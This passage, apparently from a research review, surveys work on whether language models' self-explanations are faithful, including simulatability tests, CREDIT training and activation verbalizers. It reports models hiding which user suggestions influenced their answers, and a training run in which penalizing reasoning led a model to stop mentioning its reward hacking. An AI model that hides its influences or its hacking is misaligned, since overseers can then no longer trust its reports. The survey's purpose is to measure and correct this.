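The best evidence for self-explanations comes from a test in which the predictor sees everything the model saw. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases were short descriptions of real records, such as a patient who might have heart disease. The new case in each of these pairs was another real record that differed from the first in at most two details. A separate set of moral dilemmas used different rules.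 Five language models acted as predictors.

Because a good predictor has less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that explanations achieve. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to about 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. NSG for the other models ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B.

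They also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, which avoids the problem of differing first answers in the SQuAD comparison. The table shows the averages for the top three models in each family:

| Explained models | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
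| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations helped slightly more than another model's in every family, and the difference was statistically clear. Another model's explanation still gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, close to the share on SQuAD, even though the predictors here already had the whole record.

Some of the shared benefit may come from making predictors less likely to expect a change when the model's answer stays the same. They made this mistake in 17% to 39% of such cases without an explanation, and in 12% to 20% with one. The two strongest predictors, which made it least often, gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the others gained 11 or 12. A sensible account of the main factors might reduce this mistake regardless of who wrote it.

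One example shows what a model's own explanation can add. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short tenure, while Sonnet's emphasized low pay, a junior post, age and education. In a new record, the employee had longer tenure and more education, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

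Mayne and colleagues take this lead as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, but it may not require any self-observation. A model that gives a lot of weight to time in the job may also write about time in the job because the same training produced both tendencies. The explanation would help prediction equally well whether or not the model had observed itself.

These results also cast doubt on the large advantage of step-by-step reasoning. In a test with the Qwen 3 models, short explanations for the user helped predictors more than the full reasoning, which was about five times as long. The earlier *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes/no general-knowledge questions with no passage to quote. In that paper, reasoning before the answer worked about as well as justifications after the answer. The large advantage for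 reasoning appeared on SQuAD, where the predictor couldn't see the passage.

### Can prediction measure faithfulness?

In their July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations "questionably faithful" and doubt that existing tests can determine whether they are faithful. Many of these tests change the input and observe the output. But a language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, a missing comma can change its answer, and unnatural text can make it behave strangely.

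Mayne and colleagues' design deals with much of this. They calculated that a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations reached only about 35% for each, so random variation explains less than half of the shortfall. Three wordings of the prompt gave results between 26% and 30%, and using real records avoids most of the problems with unnatural text.

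The remaining disagreement is about what "faithful" means. For Mayne and colleagues, a faithful explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. By that standard, an explanation from an unrelated model is nearly as faithful as the model's own, even though the unrelated model played no part in producing the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues mean an accurate account of the process that produced the answer, and argue that a model has no access to that process when it writes an explanation. Both can be right, because an explanation can help prediction without describing how the model reached its answer. It therefore seems better to call the NSG a measure of usefulness, and to treat only how much better the model's own explanations do than other models' as evidence about that particular model.

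An average gain is also little evidence that any single explanation is accurate. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even with the explanation (some may have been wrong without it too). In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 kept it on course and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it swerved and killed the men. A measured score would have shown that swapping the sexes changed the decision, although the swap should have made no difference under the principle GPT-5.2 cited.

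Self-explanations may also do worse when the cause is harder to find than a detail in a short record. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behavior in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained models to explain such behavior. The explanations helped weak predictors judge which edits would change the behavior, but misled strong ones with confident claims that were often wrong. They also found no sign that models trained to predict their own behavior had privileged knowledge of it.

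Another weakness of language models as predictors is that they may solve the task themselves and ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this with text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They chose test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which meant that a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. But on several datasets, a predictor given only the task and the label names scored over 70%, so it must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed its guesses only slightly.

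Hiding the names of the labels doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers replaced them with terms such as "Class_1", the most successful "explanation" only revealed which label each term stood for, and included nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation as a control, using several predictors, and testing on more of the classifier's mistakes. Mistakes are especially useful for comparing written-up scores with self-explanations, because knowing the right answer doesn't help to predict the classifier's output.

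### When people make the predictions

Hong and Roth's SQuAD study had no human predictors, but in their earlier study, 28 volunteers guessed how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without seeing its explanation of a first answer. With the explanation, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

The language models that made the same kind of predictions gained far more, about 15 points for the stronger one and 30 for the weaker. This may be partly because they could decline to guess, and did so less often when given an explanation. They also matched the volunteers' guesses only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance for a yes/no question. A large gain for GPT-5-mini is therefore weak evidence that a template or a model's reasoning would help a person.

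The volunteers' comments show how an explanation can mislead. One follow-up question was about whether police officers have a dangerous job. GPT-4 had explained its first answer by comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so a volunteer expected it to call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case of someone guessing correctly without the explanation, then switching to a wrong answer because of a persuasive detail.

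## Training a model to say what influenced its answer

Language models often leave out what influenced them when they explain their answers. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding cues to questions, such as "I think the answer is (A)". The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations often gave other reasons and didn't mention the cues.

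One remedy is to measure what influenced a model's answers to thousands of questions, then train the model to describe the results. The trained model can then explain each new answer without extra runs. Nobody computes scores for the new answer, so the explanation is a prediction of what they would be. Anyone who can rerun the model can check that prediction by measuring the influences directly.

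### Labels from answers with and without a suggestion

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, introduced a training method of this kind called CREDIT. The model first answers a short question that comes with a piece of information pointing to a particular answer, such as a guess by the user. It then answers the same question four times without that information. Here are two real cases:

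| Question | User's suggestion | Answer with the suggestion | Four answers without it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which character did Patrick Duffy play in *Dallas*? | J.R. Ewing (wrong) | J.R. Ewing | Bobby Ewing each time | Influential |
| How many houses are there in Monopoly? | 32 (right) | 32 | 32 each time | Not influential |

If $c$ is the number of the four answers that match the suggestion, the label is

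$$\begin{cases}\text{influential} & \text{if the first answer matches the suggestion and } c \le 1\\ \text{not influential} & \text{if the first answer doesn't match it, or } c \ge 3\\ \text{none (case discarded)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is leave-one-out scoring with a yes/no result, so it can miss sources that repeat each other. Zhou and colleagues' two-source prompts used sources that disagreed, so this problem didn't come up. The rule also ignores a suggestion that pushes the model toward a third answer.

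The prompt requires the model to end its answer with a line naming any information the answer depends on, or "none". CREDIT replaces only this line. If the label is "influential", the new line names the source and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise it reads "none". CREDIT then trains the model on its own reasoning and answers, with the last lines corrected. The training data include user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. There are at most two non-influential examples for each influential one, where the supply allows.

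### Eleven frontier models

Before training anything, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Each question came once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which counts both kinds of mistake equally:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{share of influential suggestions credited} + \text{share of other suggestions not credited}\bigr)$$

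A model that always credits the suggestion, or never does, scores 0.50.

| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
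| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of the models rarely credited the user's suggestion, while GPT-5 mini usually did, whether or not the suggestion had affected its answer. Whether a model credited a suggested answer also depended on how it was presented. When the system prompt presented it as an answer key, Gemini 3.1 Pro credited it in 92% of the cases where it influenced the answer and in none of the others. When the system prompt presented it as a neutral note, Gemini credited it almost every time, including in 96% of the cases where it made no difference.

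The models may have understood the instruction somewhat differently from the researchers. A model that considers a suggestion and finds it convincing might not describe its answer as depending on the user. Zhou and colleagues tried a stricter instruction, which defined dependence by what happens when the suggestion is removed, but only on three open models. One model's score rose from about 0.5 to 0.57, and the others didn't improve. So the wording probably isn't the main problem, though the frontier models might have followed the stricter version better.

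Users' wrong suggestions also seldom influenced frontier models' answers. Depending on the model, they did so on 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about misconceptions. The low rates of credit therefore concern a fairly rare event, but users can't detect it for themselves.

### What the training changed

Zhou and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These are the results for user suggestions on a separate set of 105 trivia questions:

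| Model | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions not credited | Other suggestions credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50 when the labels were shuffled among the training examples, so the improvement came from the labels, not from practice at writing the line. The four trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81 on the 1,708 questions used for the frontier models, higher than any frontier model.

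These scores make the task look easier than it is. A rule that attributes the answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two match gets 0.76 to 0.89, because models seldom give the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But users can already see whether the answer matches, so the model's statement is useful only if it separates answers the model adopted from answers it would have given anyway. Among answers that matched the suggestion, training raised balanced accuracy on the larger set from 0.52 to 0.74 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.61 to 0.75 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.55 to 0.69 for the Qwen-based DeepSeek model, though many statements were still wrong.

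The trained Qwen3-8B misreported what influenced its answer in both example cases. It answered "J.R. Ewing" and wrote that it had relied on nothing, and it answered "32" and wrote that it would not have done so without the user. Both errors are typical. Annotators examined 50 cases where the model failed to credit an influential source, and in 32 of them it had presented the adopted answer as its own knowledge. In 48 of 50 cases where it wrongly credited a source, it would have given the same answer without that source.

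When a model says of a suggestion, "I would not have given this answer without it," it has not tested that claim. Rerunning the model once without the suggestion would be much more reliable, and for a single suggestion this seems clearly better when the user can do it. One extra answer reproduces the four-answer label with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is slightly optimistic because the extra answer was one of the four.

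Training is more useful when there are many sources, because without it, measuring each source's influence takes separate reruns. Unfortunately, CREDIT is weaker in those cases. With two conflicting sources, the three main models scored 0.75 to 0.79. When the influential source was another AI's answer, the Qwen models credited it only 8% to 9% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also tested CREDIT only on questions with short answers, not on summaries.

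### Sources and tasks outside the training data

A model might learn to recognize phrases such as "I think the answer is" without learning when a source matters. Training Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone had roughly this effect. Its balanced accuracy on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, mostly because it now wrote "none" even when the tool had determined the answer.

Training on all four kinds of source worked better. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 on answers hidden in a question's metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 on claims of expertise, though it had seen neither in training. Its accuracy also rose on longer passages arguing for a false answer, from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. But it hardly improved on notes in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63), which matters because users usually can't see them.

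Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested whether this kind of training carries over to other tasks and other forms of explanation. They used two older models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, and three classification tasks. They gave each word a leave-one-out score, masking the word instead of deleting it, and the word that lowered the predicted label's probability most became the target explanation. For the tweet "I hate waking up early", for example, it might be "hate". They trained some models to name the word, others to rewrite the text with the word masked, and others to replace it so that the label would change. They then checked whether masking or replacing the word the model chose actually changed its prediction. For the 13B model on tweets, the success rates were:

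| Form of explanation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Mask the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace the word | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Masking the target words changed the label in only about 30% of the training tweets checked, so the first two rows are less poor than they look. With two possible labels, no other single word could do better, because the target is the word whose masking lowers the label's probability most. Often no single word decides the label, and a model asked for one word then can't give an explanation that passes the test.

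Training a model to name words in tweets also improved its explanations on two unseen tasks, by 7.2 points for deciding whether one sentence follows from another and by 4.4 points for sorting news by topic. Its successful explanations for news included words such as "Iraq" and "Google" instead of the emotional words common in those for tweets, so it had not simply memorized a list. The other two forms of explanation didn't transfer reliably to new tasks. But learning one form often improved the others on the same task, which suggests the model learned something about which words matter as well as how to write the explanation.

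### Admitting influence in the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may see only the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested whether training the reasoning alone is enough. Using a 2025 method called verbalization fine-tuning, they took each example where the user's suggestion was influential and inserted a sentence into the reasoning saying that the suggestion was shaping the answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B's reasoning identified influential suggestions with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the accuracy of its final line stayed at 0.50.

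One possible cause was that the training examples kept the model's original last line, which read "none" in 59% of the influential cases. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the training without teaching the model that line. The reasoning scored 0.73, but the last line still scored 0.50 and credited none of the 52 influential suggestions. This result rules out training on the original last line as the cause, and Zhou and colleagues don't identify another.

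The reasoning and the last line can also disagree under CREDIT, which changes only the last line. The reasoning often includes a draft of that line, and the final version contradicted the draft in 26% of these cases, up from 2% before training. In one case, the reasoning attributed the answer "Fidel Castro" to a tag in the question's metadata, but the final line read "none". The reasoning and the last line seem to be largely separate behaviors, so a developer who wants both to be accurate should probably train and test both.

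### Training on the wording

Training can also make reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

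In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon.

The penalty depended on what the text said, so the model could avoid it by writing something else. A label based on measured influence doesn't have this weakness. Suppose one grader penalizes any admission that a suggestion influenced the answer, while another compares the statement with the result of removing the suggestion:

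| Effect of the suggestion | Model's statement | Grader that penalizes admissions | Grader that checks the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | "I relied on your suggestion" | Penalty | Reward |
| Changed the answer | "None" | Reward | Penalty |
| Made no difference | "I relied on your suggestion" | Penalty | Penalty |
| Made no difference | "None" | Reward | Reward |

The first grader always rewards the answer "none". A grader that rewarded every admission would be just as bad, because it would teach the model to credit everything, much as GPT-5 mini did. With the second grader, the model has to identify which case applies to earn the reward.

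Even the second of these graders can fail if one case is much more common than the other. Zhou and colleagues tried a reinforcement learning version of CREDIT that rewarded statements matching the measured influence. About 79% of the answers were not influenced, so a model could earn most of the reward by always writing "none". Balanced accuracy stayed at 0.51. Ordinary CREDIT limits the number of uninfluenced examples, which probably helps it avoid this problem.

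Measured labels also cover only the influences that somebody thought to remove. Zhou and colleagues warn that a developer could use the same labels to train a model to hide its influences.

### Whether a model explains itself best

If a model has special access to its own workings, it should learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, call this the privileged access hypothesis. They trained a copy of the model under study to explain the unchanged original, then compared the copy with other models trained on the same targets.

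The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. The one closest to CREDIT describes the effect of a hint. They added a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and ran the model with and without it. They then trained the explainer to predict whether removing the hint would change the model's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

The second kind concerns changes inside the model. When it completes "Paris is the capital of", researchers can replace part of its internal activity with the activity from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether "France" becomes "Italy". The explainer learned to predict the result. For both kinds, the table shows how often the explainer got everything right when the model under study was Qwen3-8B:

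| Prediction | Trained Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Effect of changing internal activity | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

Training made by far the largest difference, but Qwen also explained Qwen better than Llama did. For the hints, a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without a hint by answering the question itself, which doesn't require inspecting its own workings. Llama has to predict the answer of a model whose knowledge differs from its own. Privileged access here may just mean having the same knowledge and habits. Karvonen and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behavior in ordinary conversations, found no such advantage.

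The third kind of explanation describes features, the patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's internal activity. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". A description $E$ is good if another language model can use it to predict where the feature will be active. The best one is

$$E^* = \arg\max_E\ \mathrm{corr}(a, \hat a_E)$$

where $a$ is the feature's actual activity on each token and $\hat a_E$ is the activity predicted from the description. In practice, the training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public collection. The explainer received the feature itself, as a list of numbers in place of a word, and had to write the description.

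The model under study here was Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how closely the descriptions of new features matched the Neuronpedia ones, and how well the explainers described the model's whole internal activity at one word, which they had not been trained to do (both out of 100):

| Explainer | New features | Whole activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (same model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
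| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Two closely related models did about as well as the model itself, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, especially on whole activity. Li, Guo and colleagues think performance depends on how similar the explainer's internal activity is to that of the model it explains. This fits the results better than any stronger form of self-knowledge. The similarity is still useful. With 0.8% of the training features, the Llama copy reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

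### Putting internal activity into words

Other methods also insert one model's activations (its internal activity) into a second model, which then answers questions about them. The second model acts as a verbaliser for activations instead of attribution scores. Patchscopes usually inserts the activations at a single word and needs no training when both models are the same. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations for the whole input and trains the second model to answer questions about them.

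*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026) tests whether the answers reveal anything about the first model. Common benchmark questions are about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. As a control, the researchers gave the second model only the text of the input and the question. On six tasks, this control averaged 64% for Llama-3.1-8B, the same as LIT and far above Patchscopes (38%). With Ministral-8B, the control scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore no evidence that the method revealed anything about the first model.

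The researchers then trained the first model on facts about invented people, such as their countries and favorite foods. When these facts matched common associations with the people's names, LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, LIT got only 3% right, although the first model had learned the shuffled facts. The second model's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently guessing from the names. With invented names and invented facts, both methods scored zero.

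In the reverse test, only the second model had learned the invented facts. A faithful description of the first model would have left them out, but LIT gave them in 12% to 45% of its answers, depending on the question. GPT-3.5 made the same kind of error when it explained word scores with its own associations. A verbaliser can add what it has already learned even when it has access to the model's internal activity.

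These results don't directly contradict the feature descriptions by Li, Guo and colleagues, because their explainer was never given the text that activated a feature and so couldn't answer from it. But the hint experiment did include the question, and a model can infer a lot from that alone. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest testing inputs on which the two models would give different answers. If the second model switches to the first model's answer after receiving the first model's activity, that activity probably contained information that the text did not.
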